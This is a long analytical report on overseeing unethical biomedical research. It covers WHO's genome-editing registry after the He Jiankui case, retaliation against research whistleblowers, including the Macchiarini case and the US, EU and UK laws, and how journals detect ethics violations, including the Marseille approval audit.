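WHO has no powers of investigation, so it could not have entered the hospital, seized He Jiankui's files or forced a ministry to reply. *Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) explains that this would be hard to change by treaty, because sovereign states can refuse to join, leave later in most cases, or sign and never write the obligations into their own law. The paper recommends working through organisations that can refuse to cooperate with a researcher, such as funders, journals, biotechnology companies and fertility clinics.

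In He's case, the journal might have had the most influence. He wanted to publish in Nature, and a letter from its editors refusing ever to print such a paper might have influenced him more than Porteus's half-hour lecture. He also needed embryologists and clinicians to carry out the transfers, so a warning to the clinics that employed them could have stopped the work even if the ministry did nothing.

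WHO can also speak publicly. In July 2019 its Director-General called on regulators everywhere not to approve clinical uses of heritable editing. The committee reports that this call "was heeded", citing Russia, where the health ministry announced that it would not approve a researcher's plans. But by the committee's own account, the ministry was responding to the researcher's public statements, so it may have refused even without the call. He Jiankui told no regulator what he was planning, so a general appeal not to approve such work would not have affected him.

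If some Chinese officials already knew about the experiment, as Church believes, a report to the authorities might only have alerted He. WHO could reduce this risk by sending a serious report to two independent partners, such as a ministry and a journal, although each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Because WHO also answers to its member states, its staff might hesitate to embarrass a powerful one, which is another reason to set the publication deadline in advance.

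### What exists in 2026

When the recommendations came out, UN News' *UN reports ‘leap forward’ in regulating DNA-altering technology to benefit all* (2021) reported that WHO would convene a small expert committee on the registry's next steps and gather participants to develop the reporting mechanism. Five years later, the registry is the only one of these tools clearly in operation.

In August 2026, WHO's registry page still described a pilot phase and referred to the second phase in the future tense. The page may have been out of date, but WHO would have had to tell researchers if it had started accepting embryo research, so the second phase has probably not begun. The status of the separate preclinical registry is harder to judge, because another organisation could be hosting it under a different name.

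There is less evidence about the expert panel. As of May 2026, WHO's overview page on genome editing lists the original committee's outputs: the recommendations, a governance framework, the registry, the Director-General's statement and reports of its work. It mentions neither a panel nor a reporting mechanism. A panel could still be meeting without publicity, but if so, it has not been issuing the prominent public warnings that the committee wanted.

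A reporting mechanism that researchers can't find is of little more use than one that doesn't exist. The National Academies and the Royal Society wanted a "highly visible, easily discoverable" place to report, and a frightened postdoctoral researcher will not search for long. Even if an office in Geneva accepts such reports, it would not have helped anyone who didn't already know about it.

The committee also asked WHO to start reviewing progress within three years and to finish the review within 18 months. The review should therefore have begun by July 2024 and ended by January 2026. No published review is easy to find, though WHO may have carried one out internally. A lack of funding is one plausible reason for the slow progress. The committee had warned against giving WHO tasks without funding, and it expected the COVID-19 pandemic to limit attention to genome editing.

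WHO's *Launch of TArGET Health* (2026) describes a tool that helps governments and others assess a new health technology and choose how to govern it. WHO developed it with the OECD, and it is due online in November 2026. The tool is not a channel for reporting a particular experiment.

A death in Shanghai shows why someone needs to monitor registry entries. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl died seven days after receiving a gene-editing treatment for a condition that causes developmental delay. The public did not learn of her death until July 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Child's death spotlights clinical trial concerns in China* (2026). Retraction Watch (2026), which investigated the case with the journal Science, found that nobody had updated the study's ClinicalTrials.gov entry for more than a year. The treatment was somatic, so this was the kind of trial that WHO's registry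 exists to track.

An out-of-date entry is weak evidence of trouble, because so many trials have one. But there are far fewer gene-editing trials than drug trials, so a panel could write to the researchers behind every neglected entry to ask how the participants were. The researchers in this case might have lied or not replied, but a direct question would have made the death harder to keep quiet. Instead, the press investigation prompted inquiries by the university and a journal, as a follow-up by Retraction Watch (2026) reports. In November the Chinese authorities fired two researchers and disciplined several others, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026).

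The rules on heritable editing may also diverge further. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on it from its national guidelines in 2025, after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes a meeting in Pretoria in October 2025 that opened a wider consultation on whether the country should ever allow it. If a country does approve a trial, WHO's registry will need to list it, and anyone who receives a report about edited embryos will first have to check whether the work is legal where it is done.

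## Retaliation against whistleblowers and the laws meant to prevent it

WHO's committee wanted protection for anyone who reports a concern about genome editing. But WHO can't stop a hospital from dismissing a doctor, so a whistleblower's safety depends mostly on the employer and on national law. Employers have often treated whistleblowers badly, and most of the laws leave out some of the people who tend to hear about forbidden research.

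### What whistleblowers say happened to them

The most detailed evidence on researchers is about thirty years old. In 1993 the US Office of Research Integrity commissioned a survey of whistleblowers in closed misconduct cases. Its *Annual Report 1995* (1996) gives results for 68 of them. Sixty-nine percent reported at least one negative consequence, and 25 percent (17 people) reported a serious one, such as losing a position or being refused tenure, a promotion or a pay rise. Others lost research money or travel funds, waited longer for decisions on papers and grants, or found that colleagues avoided them. The consequences occurred both during and after the investigation, whether or not the allegation was upheld, and the whistleblowers most often blamed institutional officials for the worst of them.

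The Los Angeles Times' *A Question of Integrity* reports that two in five of the 68 whistleblowers were pressured to drop their allegations or faced countercharges of misconduct. It describes all 68 as people whose allegations were upheld, but this must be a mistake, since the office's summary compares substantiated allegations with unsubstantiated ones.

About 62 percent of the 68 whistleblowers judged the overall effect of reporting on their careers and personal lives to be neutral, 28 percent called it negative, and 10 percent called it mixed. Four in five said they would or probably would report again. Even among those who had suffered severe consequences, more than half would do so again.

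The sample came from the office's files, so it leaves out many people. Universities did not have to tell the office about allegations they dismissed after a first look. The sample also excludes anyone who complained only to a supervisor or kept quiet, and anyone who reported an unapproved experiment with honest data, which is not research misconduct under the federal definition. People who had left science were probably harder to trace. It's hard to say which way these gaps bias the figures, since a complaint that goes nowhere may provoke less retaliation or may leave the person who made it more exposed.

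The office tried to repeat the study, and a notice titled *Evaluating the Impact on Whistleblowers Who Report Research Misconduct* announced new interviews by 2009. *Whistleblowers in Research Misconduct Cases* (Greene, Bonito and colleagues, 2011) explains that officials had come to interpret the confidentiality rules so strictly that the office could not give the researchers any whistleblowers' names. The researchers interviewed 102 university research integrity officers instead.

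About 27 percent of the officers who answered a question on difficult cases had dealt with a complainant who was suffering retaliation from the accused, and 21 percent with one whose colleagues were shunning them. The officers usually responded by transferring the complainant to another job. This may well protect complainants, but it also means they have to leave the laboratory. Only 58 percent of the officers said they raised possible harmful consequences when a complainant first contacted them, and a third explained that the institution's lawyer works primarily for the institution.

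Byrn, Redman and Merz note in *A pilot study of universities' willingness to solicit whistleblowers* that more than two decades had passed since the only interview study of whistleblowers in academic research. They asked officials at 25 heavily funded American institutions whether they would pass on an invitation to take part in a new interview study, and 41 percent of the officials replied.

In the European survey described earlier, Horbach and colleagues found that seven percent of researchers with permanent posts mentioned a bad outcome, and none of those on temporary contracts did. This should not reassure junior staff much, because most of them had not reported anything and the survey largely missed people who had left.

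The largest body of newer evidence comes from business. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* (Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos) studied up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government. More than a third of the employees said the firm had fired them, and only 21 percent of cases involved no retaliation. These figures come from the whistleblowers' own lawsuits and may overstate how common retaliation is, because people who had lost a job had more reason to sue.

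Dey and colleagues also used public records to compare the whistleblowers with co-workers in similar positions. The whistleblowers' incomes were about 7 to 9 percent lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the gap remained ten years after the lawsuit. The estimate is rough because it relies on the median income of each person's neighbourhood. Most of the loss fell on rank-and-file employees, while middle and senior managers did not appear to lose much. That fits the idea that reporting is less risky for senior people, although the established scientists He Jiankui confided in kept quiet.

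### The Macchiarini case

The Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, a leading European medical university, recruited the Italian surgeon Paolo Macchiarini in 2010. In 2011 and 2012, he gave three patients at the university hospital next door plastic windpipes that his team had seeded with the patients' own stem cells. The cells were meant to turn the plastic into living tissue. Macchiarini and his co-authors described the first operation as a success in *The Lancet*. One patient died within months and another in January 2014. The third spent years in intensive care and died in 2017.

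Four doctors at the hospital, Matthias Corbascio, Thomas Fux, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo and Oscar Simonson, had looked after these patients or worked with Macchiarini. In 2014 they compared his papers with the medical records and reported to the institute's vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, that the papers made the patients sound far healthier than they were and that the operations lacked proper ethics approval. Pierre Delaere, a Belgian surgeon with no connection to the hospital, complained separately about the published claims.

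Macchiarini had already countered by accusing Grinnemo of plagiarism in a grant application, and the institute reproached Grinnemo for carelessness. The four doctors say that hospital managers threatened their jobs. They also faced a police complaint for reading the patients' records, which were the evidence for their report. Hospitals need to stop staff from browsing patient files, but doctors can't show that a paper is false without comparing it with the records.

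The institute asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired surgeon from Uppsala University, to investigate the four doctors' allegations. In May 2015 Gerdin concluded that Macchiarini had committed misconduct. Hamsten, who led the institute, considered Macchiarini's reply and overruled Gerdin that August, finding carelessness but no misconduct. The institute had recruited Macchiarini and kept him on, so Hamsten had an interest in the outcome.

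A Swedish television documentary in January 2016 showed what had happened to the patients, which the internal report had not. Hamsten resigned within weeks, and the institute dismissed Macchiarini in March. In 2017 a national expert panel found misconduct in six papers, and in June 2018 the institute's new president, Ole Petter Ottersen, reversed the earlier clearance.

Ottersen held seven researchers responsible for misconduct, including Grinnemo as a co-author of the *Lancet* paper. He gave a larger group of co-authors, including others among the four whistleblowers, the lesser verdict of blameworthy. The argument for this is that authors are responsible for what they sign, and reporting a false paper years later doesn't undo having helped to publish it. But people who took part in a study are often the only ones who can prove what went wrong. If they expect the same punishment as the person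 they report, the safest thing for them is to say nothing. Competition authorities deal with a similar problem by cutting the fines of the first cartel member to confess. A research institution could similarly record co-authors' responsibility accurately but reduce the penalty for those who come forward.

The criminal courts took longer. In 2022 a district court convicted Macchiarini of causing bodily harm to one patient and gave him a suspended sentence. In June 2023 the Svea Court of Appeal convicted him of gross assault against all three patients and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Sweden's Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

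Sweden also took the decision on misconduct away from employers. Since January 2020, universities have had to refer suspected fabrication, falsification and plagiarism to the National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct. Under this system, Hamsten could not have cleared Macchiarini himself. But the board does not run the hospitals where whistleblowers work, and its creation does not prevent managers there from retaliating against them. Other authorities still handle cases of missing ethics approval.

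### Who the laws protect, and how

To get legal protection, a whistleblower must be someone the law covers, report a kind of wrongdoing it covers to a recipient it recognizes, and complain about any retaliation in time. The HHS regulation on research misconduct, revised in 2024, is the most specific to science, but employment laws usually give whistleblowers more legal options.

| | HHS regulation (2024 revision) | US law for staff of federal grantees | EU directive (2019) | UK employment law |
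|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Complainants, witnesses and committee members acting in good faith | Employees of grantees, contractors and subcontractors | People who learn of a breach through work, including contractors, volunteers, trainees and former staff | Workers, including agency staff |
| What they must report | Fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in research linked to the Public Health Service | Waste, gross mismanagement or lawbreaking connected with a grant; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including medicines and public health | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, dangers to health or safety, and some other wrongs |
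| To whom | The institution or HHS | A listed recipient, such as an inspector general, a grant official or a responsible manager | The employer's channel or a national authority; the public in some cases | The employer or a designated regulator; others on stricter conditions |
| Burden of proof in a retaliation claim | None specified | The employee shows that the report contributed to the harm; the employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | The employer must justify the harm once the employee shows a report and a detriment | The employer must explain a detriment; the rules on dismissal vary |
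| Remedy | Reasonable efforts by the institution to protect or restore the person's position | Reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal costs | Compensation and interim relief through national law | Compensation with no upper limit; sometimes an interim order after a dismissal |
| Deadline | None specified | Three years | Set by each country | Three months, which a 2025 Act provides for extending to six |

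The HHS regulation requires institutions to take all reasonable and practical steps to protect people who report in good faith. It gives them no right to sue and sets out no procedure for deciding whether retaliation occurred. In 1993 Congress told the department to write standards for handling retaliation, and the Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Guidelines for Institutions and Whistleblowers* (1995) were meant to serve in the meantime. Pascal (2006), in *Complainant Issues in Research Misconduct*, still expected the office to start drafting the standards within a year or two. The regulation's 2024 revision still leaves the process largely to institutions.

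Under the voluntary guidelines, an institution offers the whistleblower either an investigation by an impartial panel or binding arbitration. The two sides can settle at any point, but a settlement must not stop the whistleblower from cooperating with a misconduct investigation. The process should take no more than 180 days. If the institution follows the steps, the office accepts the result without reviewing its merits. A whistleblower who turns down the offer can still go to court under other laws, but the institution has then met its federal duty.

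Pascal, who worked at the office, describes only a few outcomes. One institution found that it had retaliated and took remedial steps, another case was settled during arbitration, and a large university cleared itself after a long investigation. These are too few to show whether the guidelines work. Their obvious weakness is that an institution accused of retaliation picks the panel that judges it.

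American researchers on federal grants have a stronger law, which Congress made permanent in 2016 and which puts most of the burden of proof on the employer. A postdoctoral researcher whose contract ended a month after a complaint would need to show that the complaint played some part in the decision, and the timing alone can be enough for this first step. The university would then have to prove that it would have ended the contract anyway. But the law doesn't protect a report to a newspaper or a foreign ministry, because neither is on its list of recipients.

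The European Union's directive reverses the burden of proof in a similar way and covers more kinds of working relationship. Whoever receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and normally say within three months what they have done about it. A whistleblower may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or straight away if there is an imminent danger to the public. Whistleblowers aren't liable for breaching a confidentiality clause if the report was necessary to reveal the wrongdoing. The Karolinska doctors could have used several of these provisions if the directive had been in force in 2014, but they would first have had to show that the operations broke one of the EU laws it lists, such as the rules on medicines or human tissue. The directive probably wouldn't cover a report of plagiarism in a history department.

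In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 added whistleblower protection to employment law. PCaW's *Whistleblowing the inside story* recounts that advisers on a national advice line ask callers how long they have been in the job and whether they have suffered for speaking up, because both affect a claim. Few scientists know these conditions, and someone who spends three months trying to settle the matter with a head of department may already be too late to bring a claim.

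None of these remedies easily restores a scientific career, because even if a court orders an employer to pay a salary, it can't make other scientists want to work with the whistleblower. The Scientist described Carolyn Phinney, an American researcher who blew the whistle and won $1.246 million in court but was left unemployed and with post-traumatic stress disorder.

### Students, collaborators and people abroad

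Students depend heavily on the people they might report. The HHS regulation counts students as members of an institution, and Pascal lists the loss of a degree among the forms of retaliation that the office's guidelines cover. Employment laws protect students less reliably, because a doctoral student with a contract is a worker in many European countries, while one on a scholarship in Britain or the United States may not be. Retaliation against students is also harder to prove, because a supervisor can do a great deal of damage by writing a lukewarm reference or taking months to read a dissertation chapter, and neither looks much like an adverse action.

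The officers interviewed by Greene and colleagues described 23 percent of their most recent complainants as junior. More than half of the people who had approached an officer but not filed an allegation were junior. That group included only 11 people, so the comparison is very weak evidence.

Whistleblowers who report a collaborator at another institution are most likely to be harmed by someone other than their employer. Suppose a scientist in Boston reports a partner in Houston, and the partner then drops the scientist from a joint paper and warns others in the field against them. Laws that forbid employers to retaliate don't cover this. The HHS regulation might, since it refers to retaliation by an institution or one of its members, but it leaves enforcement to the institution in Houston.

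Most of He Jiankui's confidants were in this position, and they were also in another country. If Porteus had reported what he heard, the HHS regulation would not have applied, since there was no sign of faked data or Public Health Service money. The law for federal grantees might have protected him from retaliation by Stanford if he had told a responsible university official or an inspector general, and if a plan to edit a few embryos counted as a danger to public health. That law would not have covered a report to the Chinese health authorities. The EU directive would have been little use to a European confidant, because an experiment in Shenzhen doesn't normally break EU law.

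British law fits the situation best because it applies to wrongdoing anywhere in the world and covers a likely danger to any individual's health. A scientist employed at a London university could therefore have told the university about the plan and been protected against any reprisals from it. But Stanford was never likely to dismiss Porteus for reporting He, nor was a London university likely to dismiss one of its own scientists for doing so. These scientists risked losing goodwill, invitations and future collaborations, which employment law doesn't protect.

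The nurses, embryologists and junior researchers in Shenzhen faced the greatest risk of retaliation, and no American or European law could have helped them much. *Whistleblowing as an anti-corruption strategy in health and pharmaceutical organizations*, a 2022 review of research on low- and middle-income countries, describes health workers who were demoted, referred to psychiatrists or falsely charged with crimes after reporting wrongdoing. An international channel can't offer such a person another job, but it can keep their name from the local authorities, so confidentiality matters more to local staff than any legal remedy.

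### Rewards under the False Claims Act

Protection from retaliation is meant to leave whistleblowers no worse off, but those who sue under the False Claims Act can also receive large sums of money. The act allows a private person to sue on the government's behalf anyone who knowingly uses a false statement to get federal money. The person files the complaint in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If the suit succeeds, the defendant can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. The whistleblower normally gets 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government joins, and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't.

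A grant application with fabricated data can be a false claim. Joseph Thomas, a former laboratory analyst at Duke University, sued the university, alleging that a technician had faked data on mouse lungs for years and that Duke had used the results in applications and reports for some 30 federal grants. In 2019, about six years into the case, Duke agreed to pay $112.5 million, of which Thomas received $33.75 million, or 30 percent.

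Unlike Thomas, who had worked at Duke, Sholto David had never worked at the institution he sued, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. David, a biologist in Wales, examined images in papers by Dana-Farber scientists, found what looked like copied and altered ones, and wrote about them on a blog in January 2024. He also sued under the False Claims Act. Dana-Farber agreed in December 2025 to pay $15 million, of which David's share was about $2.6 million. The retaliation laws would have been irrelevant to him, since he had no job there to lose. The Act let him bring a case without inside access, when an employee might have been too afraid to bring it.

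David's route won't work for everyone who spots a suspicious image. Courts can throw out a suit based on already public information, unless the person suing is an original source of it. The person also has to show that the false statement mattered to the funding decision, and that the institution knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Hill, in *Reducing Whistleblower Risk*, calls herself an unsuccessful whistleblower. She and a second observer believed they had seen a colleague record made-up numbers. She spent 14 years trying to prove it, including through a False Claims Act suit that she lost.

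Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower under the Act can expect a reward of about $140,000. Losing $5,500 to $6,500 a year for a decade would add up to $55,000 to $65,000, so on these figures the reward more than covers the lost income. But the $140,000 is an average, probably raised a good deal by a few very large payments. A junior researcher deciding whether to sue has to consider that they will wait years for any money and may never receive it. The Act also forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and agents, who have three years to claim reinstatement and double their lost pay.

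Rewards depend directly on how much money the government lost, not on the danger to patients. He Jiankui's experiment involved no known American grant, so nobody could have sued over it under the Act. The Act would also have been useless against Halford's privately funded trial on St. Kitts or the Canadian horsepox experiment, and Macchiarini's operations in Stockholm were a matter for Swedish law. Even a federally funded researcher who runs an unapproved trial may not have lied to get the grant. A plan to do something forbidden is not yet a false claim, so the Act doesn't reward the early warning that might prevent harm. In principle it could even reward waiting, since the recovery grows as the government pays out more, though someone who waits risks another person suing first.

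### Harm to people who did nothing wrong

Being accused of misconduct can harm a researcher in much the same way as accusing someone else. The Research Triangle Institute, which ran the whistleblower survey for the Office of Research Integrity, also surveyed researchers whom an inquiry or investigation had not found guilty. It received 54 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 64 percent. Sixty percent of respondents reported at least one negative consequence, and 17 percent reported a severe one, such as losing a position, a promotion or a pay rise. For most of those who reported consequences, the problems began during the inquiry or investigation, and for 65 percent they continued after the researcher had been cleared.

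| | Whistleblowers (68) | Accused and cleared (54) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one negative consequence | 69% | 60% |
| A severe consequence | 25% | 17% |
| Overall effect on career mostly neutral | 62% (career and personal life together) | 57% |

Lubalin and Matheson (1999) compared the two surveys in *The fallout*. Whistleblowers suffered more, and more severely, during the case, but the accused seemed to fare worse afterwards in their personal lives. Of the 54 accused, 78 percent said the accusation had harmed their mental health, and nearly half said the same of their physical health. Their careers suffered less, with 94 percent still doing research and 71 percent working at the same institution.

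"Cleared" here means that the evidence did not establish misconduct under the federal definition, and some of these people had faced discipline for other failings. It does not mean that most of the accusers lied, since an honest colleague can misread a notebook. But the accused often named the complainant as a source of further trouble, so some accusers may have kept pursuing them after the case ended.

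Universities did little to repair the damage. Thirty of the 54 said their institution had done nothing to restore their reputation, in four cases at their own request. Only nine said anyone had asked them what might help. Lubalin and Matheson advise institutions to act quickly and limit who knows about a case, which would help both sides. They also advise warning both sides that they are likely to suffer more if the case becomes notorious or if they hire a lawyer. The advice about lawyers may reverse cause and effect, since people hire lawyers when a case is already going badly.

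Confidentiality is the main protection for the accused. During a proceeding, the 2024 revision limits disclosure of names to those who need to know, which may include journals, ethics committees and collaborating institutions. The limit ends once the institution makes its final decision on misconduct. Pascal warns that a complainant who talks too freely can face discipline or, if the allegation fails, a defamation suit. Only 23 percent of the officers whom Greene and colleagues interviewed told complainants that they might lose their protection if they broke confidentiality.

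Secrecy also protects guilty researchers, which can harm patients. While the Karolinska Institute considered its verdict on Macchiarini, outsiders had little way of knowing what his colleagues had found in the records. An ethics committee or hospital that might let the accused treat more people needs to know about the allegation, even if the public doesn't yet.

The other safeguard is a test of good faith. Under the HHS regulation, a complainant must reasonably believe the allegation, given what they know at the time, and must not recklessly ignore evidence against it. Pascal says "mere suspicion" isn't enough. The EU directive similarly requires reasonable grounds, and member states must penalise people who knowingly report falsehoods. British law used to require good faith, meaning an honest motive. Parliament dropped that condition in 2013, but a tribunal can now reduce compensation by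 up to a quarter if the person reported in bad faith.

Britain's change was sensible. A person with a grudge may examine a rival's data more closely than anyone else, and a person suing for a share of $112.5 million isn't acting purely for science. The complainant's motive matters less to the accused than whether the complainant had evidence and was careful with it.

A strict test of belief can still deter people from reporting something alarming that they have heard but can't check. Pascal suggests that they talk privately with an integrity officer before making a formal allegation. But 93 percent of the officers in the 2011 study said they tell complainants that officers must follow up on any material information about misconduct. Greene and colleagues therefore suggest describing the situation as a hypothetical, without names, until the person has decided whether to make an allegation.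 This works for a doubtful figure in a paper, but an officer who hears only a hypothetical can't stop an embryo transfer planned for next month.

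## Journals as late detectors of unethical research

A journal editor can ask for proof of ethics approval without anyone in the author's laboratory risking their job. Most researchers will answer, because they need publications to win posts and grants. But editors usually receive a manuscript after the experiment has ended, when participants have already taken the drug or given blood. A check at that stage can expose an unethical study, and the prospect of one may deter others, but it rarely protects the people who took part.

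### What an editor can ask for

When a journal receives a paper on human participants, its staff usually look for statements that an ethics committee approved the study and that the participants consented, and for a registration number if the study is a clinical trial. If nothing is missing, an editor may send the paper to referees, outside scientists who judge whether it deserves publication. Some journals also request the raw data or check the images with software, often only once they are inclined to accept the paper. After publication, any reader can raise a doubt with the journal or on PubPeer, a website for public comments on papers.

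| What the editor asks for | What it can reveal | How a researcher can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval number | No approval, or one number on many unrelated studies | Invent a number or reuse a real one |
| Registration number | Late registration; changed outcomes | Register late and hope that nobody compares the dates |
| Consent statement | Participants who never agreed, or agreed to something else | Copy the standard sentence |
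| Raw data | Invented patients; results that don't match the paper | Refuse, citing patients' privacy |
| Images | Copied or altered pictures | Generate new fakes |
| Referees' opinions | Implausible timing or recruitment; missing safety measures | Try another journal |

Most of these checks confirm that a statement is present, but not that it is true. Some publishers require authors to upload the approval document, but Frank, Florens and colleagues (2023), in *Raising concerns on questionable ethics approvals*, found that few had adopted the practice. An editor who has the document can compare the approved study with the one in the manuscript. An approval number alone doesn't allow this comparison or show that a committee approved anything.

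### He Jiankui's manuscripts

He Jiankui wrote two papers, one about the twins and one about laboratory work on human and animal embryos. The first, "Birth of Twins After Genome Editing for HIV Resistance", was 4,699 words long, according to MIT Technology Review (2019), which obtained both drafts and printed excerpts.

He Jiankui had submitted his research to *Nature* by about 19 November 2018, a week before the news broke. Three people told MIT Technology Review that the editors at first thought it worth sending to referees. If the editors had the paper on the twins by then, its title alone showed them that gene-edited children existed, so they may have known before Doudna, who heard on 22 November. They cancelled the review on 26 November, after the story became public. According to one person copied on some of the correspondence, they said they did so because He's university had disavowed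 any knowledge of the work. *Nature* declined to comment on a confidential submission.

The Associated Press sent copies of He Jiankui's manuscript, under strict confidentiality, to at least three senior American researchers for comment. One of them, the University of Pennsylvania gene-editing specialist Kiran Musunuru, writes in *We need to know what happened to CRISPR twins Lulu and Nana* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) that the data showed extensive mosaicism in both embryos, which the draft didn't mention. The twins might therefore have no protection from HIV in parts of their bodies. He Jiankui had tested only a few cells from each embryo, so he could not rule out harmful edits in the rest. A competent referee would have had scientific grounds to reject the paper even if the research had been ethical.

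Later on the day of He's talk at the Hong Kong summit, Ferrell asked bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review, whether it would take the manuscript quickly. The editors replied that they needed 48 hours and might refuse work that was illegal or unethical, and they never heard back.

By 3 December the paper was with referees at *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, which had asked for it, according to one source. *JAMA* used 11 referees, about three times the usual number. One of them, George Church, noticed that it wasn't clear whether the twins had been conceived and born at the hospital that had supposedly approved the experiment. Church worried that publication could set a precedent for accepting papers with inadequate approval. He says *JAMA* rejected the manuscript in January 2019.

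By then, revising the paper would have been hard anyway. The authorities had reportedly seized He's data, his team had scattered, and nobody was available to answer a referee's questions or run another test.

The case for releasing the paper is that regulators could better judge other researchers' plans to edit embryos if they knew what went wrong in Shenzhen. Musunuru argues that secrecy served only He's chance of a prestigious publication, which the scientific community didn't owe him. MIT Technology Review asked a dozen experts, who all opposed publication in a scholarly journal but wanted to read the manuscript. A public archive could satisfy both wishes by hosting the text and data, with critical comments attached, without giving He a journal publication to list on his CV.

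*The CRISPR Journal* did publish one article co-written by He Jiankui, in November 2018. It proposed ethical principles for genetic researchers and urged respect for the autonomy of participants and of edited children. The journal later retracted it because He had failed to disclose his conflicts of interest, as Futurism reported. The most important conflict was presumably that he was already running the kind of experiment the article discussed. An editor would have struggled to discover this, since journals rely on authors to declare their own interests.

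### Whether an editor should alert the authorities

*Nature* later published an editorial asking who could have prevented the experiment by raising the alarm. Its editors could not have prevented the twins' birth, but a second woman in the trial became pregnant around the time they had the manuscript. A call to the Chinese health ministry might have got both families independent medical care.

Editors promise authors confidentiality, but the main guidance for editors allows exceptions. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body that advises journals, says that an editor should not simply reject a suspicious paper without pursuing the concern. Under COPE's flowchart for ethical problems in a submitted manuscript, the editor first asks the author to explain. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the editor suspends the review and takes the concern to the author's employer, then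 to a body such as a medical regulator if the employer does nothing. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors also lets editors break confidentiality over allegations of fraud or dishonesty, but expects them to tell the author.

This procedure suits a doubtful paper about a finished study, but it works badly when the experiment is still in progress, because the author learns of the suspicion first and can hide records or rush to treat the next patient. The author's institution may also be involved. COPE suggests reminding an unresponsive institution every three to six months, which is too slow for an experiment involving a nine-month pregnancy.

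When people may still be in danger, an editor should contact the responsible health authority directly, before or at the same time as contacting the author. The editor can limit the breach of confidentiality by passing on only the researcher's name, the hospital and the claimed approval, and withholding the scientific details. Soon after the births, *Nature Biotechnology*'s editors wrote in *The blind babymaker* that researchers "have a responsibility to report rogue practitioners to regulators". The editorial doesn't mention editors who receive a rogue practitioner's manuscript, but it is hard to see why they should have a weaker duty than a colleague who heard a rumour.

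### One approval number, 258 papers

Journals sometimes publish evidence of a violation and don't notice it for years. The clearest example involves the Institut Hospitalo-Universitaire Méditerranée Infection in Marseille, whose founder, the microbiologist Didier Raoult, promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19.

Frank and colleagues, some of them independent researchers, noticed that papers from the institute kept citing the same ethics approval numbers. They searched for the numbers on Google Scholar, then went through PubPeer comments and 25 years of publications by senior staff, and found 456 studies that raised ethical or legal concerns. Of these, 248 cited a single approval, number 09-022, although they covered adults and children, healthy and obese people, and countries including France, Senegal, Niger and Saudi Arabia. Another 39 gave no approval number.

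One approval can properly cover several papers from the same study, so its repeated use was suspicious but not conclusive. At the time, the group had seen only an outline of the approval. The group wrote to 85 journals, and 19 had replied by the time its paper came out.

The group later used France's freedom-of-information procedure and other requests to obtain 23 of the approval documents. *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance* (Frank, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports that approval 09-022 allowed the institute to culture bacteria from stool samples already in its laboratory, but not to take samples specially for research. By April 2026 the group had found 258 papers that cited this approval, including some that described vaginal swabs, urine or blood. It judged that at most 23 of the 258 might fall within the approval's scope. Another approval was for a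 retrospective study of joint fluid from children, but a paper cited it for throat swabs from 7,217 healthy children in Israel. A trial of hydroxychloroquine in 80 patients cited an approval for research on how people medicate themselves.

The larger audit began with 2,674 publications and found concerns about 853. The group had obtained approval documents for 374 papers, and it counted 304 of these (81 percent) that went beyond what the committee had approved. Elsewhere, the audit report gives the count as 283 (76 percent). An editor with the approval document could have seen most of these mismatches by comparing it with the paper.

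Matching documents wouldn't have been enough, because most of the approvals came from the institute's own ethics committee. French law requires an independent regional committee to approve research that takes samples beyond ordinary care. Government inspectors found that the six members of the institute's committee were close to the institute or had an interest in the research, and that the form the committee used did not set out the study protocol.

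The audit has weaknesses. The group did not register its analysis in advance and could not have a second person check every paper. Many articles described their methods so vaguely that the group couldn't tell which rules applied, but it kept them on the list. Editors persuaded the group to drop 18 of the 871 papers it had originally reported, a low rate of admitted error, though many journals have not finished investigating. An ethics committee at Aix-Marseille University found possible problems in only two of 269 papers. That is difficult to believe, since journals had already retracted more than two, and a separate report commissioned by the university found that all eight papers it examined broke French law or the Declaration of Helsinki.

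The institute's current director, Pierre-Edouard Fournier, replied that some samples, such as stool, needed no prior approval. According to La Santé Publique's *IHU de Marseille : des scientifiques chargent à nouveau Didier Raoult* (2026), he also said that nobody had found any breach since the institute introduced reforms. His first point is fair for samples left over from a patient's treatment, but much weaker for the 426 papers that involved healthy volunteers, who were not having treatment.

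Journals acted slowly and unevenly. In late 2022, the publisher PLOS attached expressions of concern (formal warnings to readers) to 49 papers. A year later, Elsevier announced it was "confidentially consulting with the authors" and sometimes their institution, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier investigating articles linked to controversial French researcher* (2023). It also appointed the microbiologist Jim Gray as an outside adviser, as Retraction Watch's *Embattled researcher Didier Raoult earns dozens more expressions of concern* (2024) reported. Elsevier has since issued 170 expressions of concern, but it had not finished its investigation when the follow-up audit appeared in August 2026.

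By April 2026, publishers had retracted 64 of the 853 Marseille papers and issued 270 expressions of concern, leaving more than 500 papers with no public action. The institute's most influential hydroxychloroquine paper came out in March 2020 and had thousands of citations by the time the journal retracted it in 2024.

Regulators intervened while at least one study was still running. Researchers at the institute had taken rectal and vaginal swabs from their own medical students, who were in a poor position to refuse. The ethics committee's opinion said that an independent committee had to approve the study first, but the French medicines agency found that the institute had supplied a version of the opinion without that condition. The agency halted the study in June 2022.

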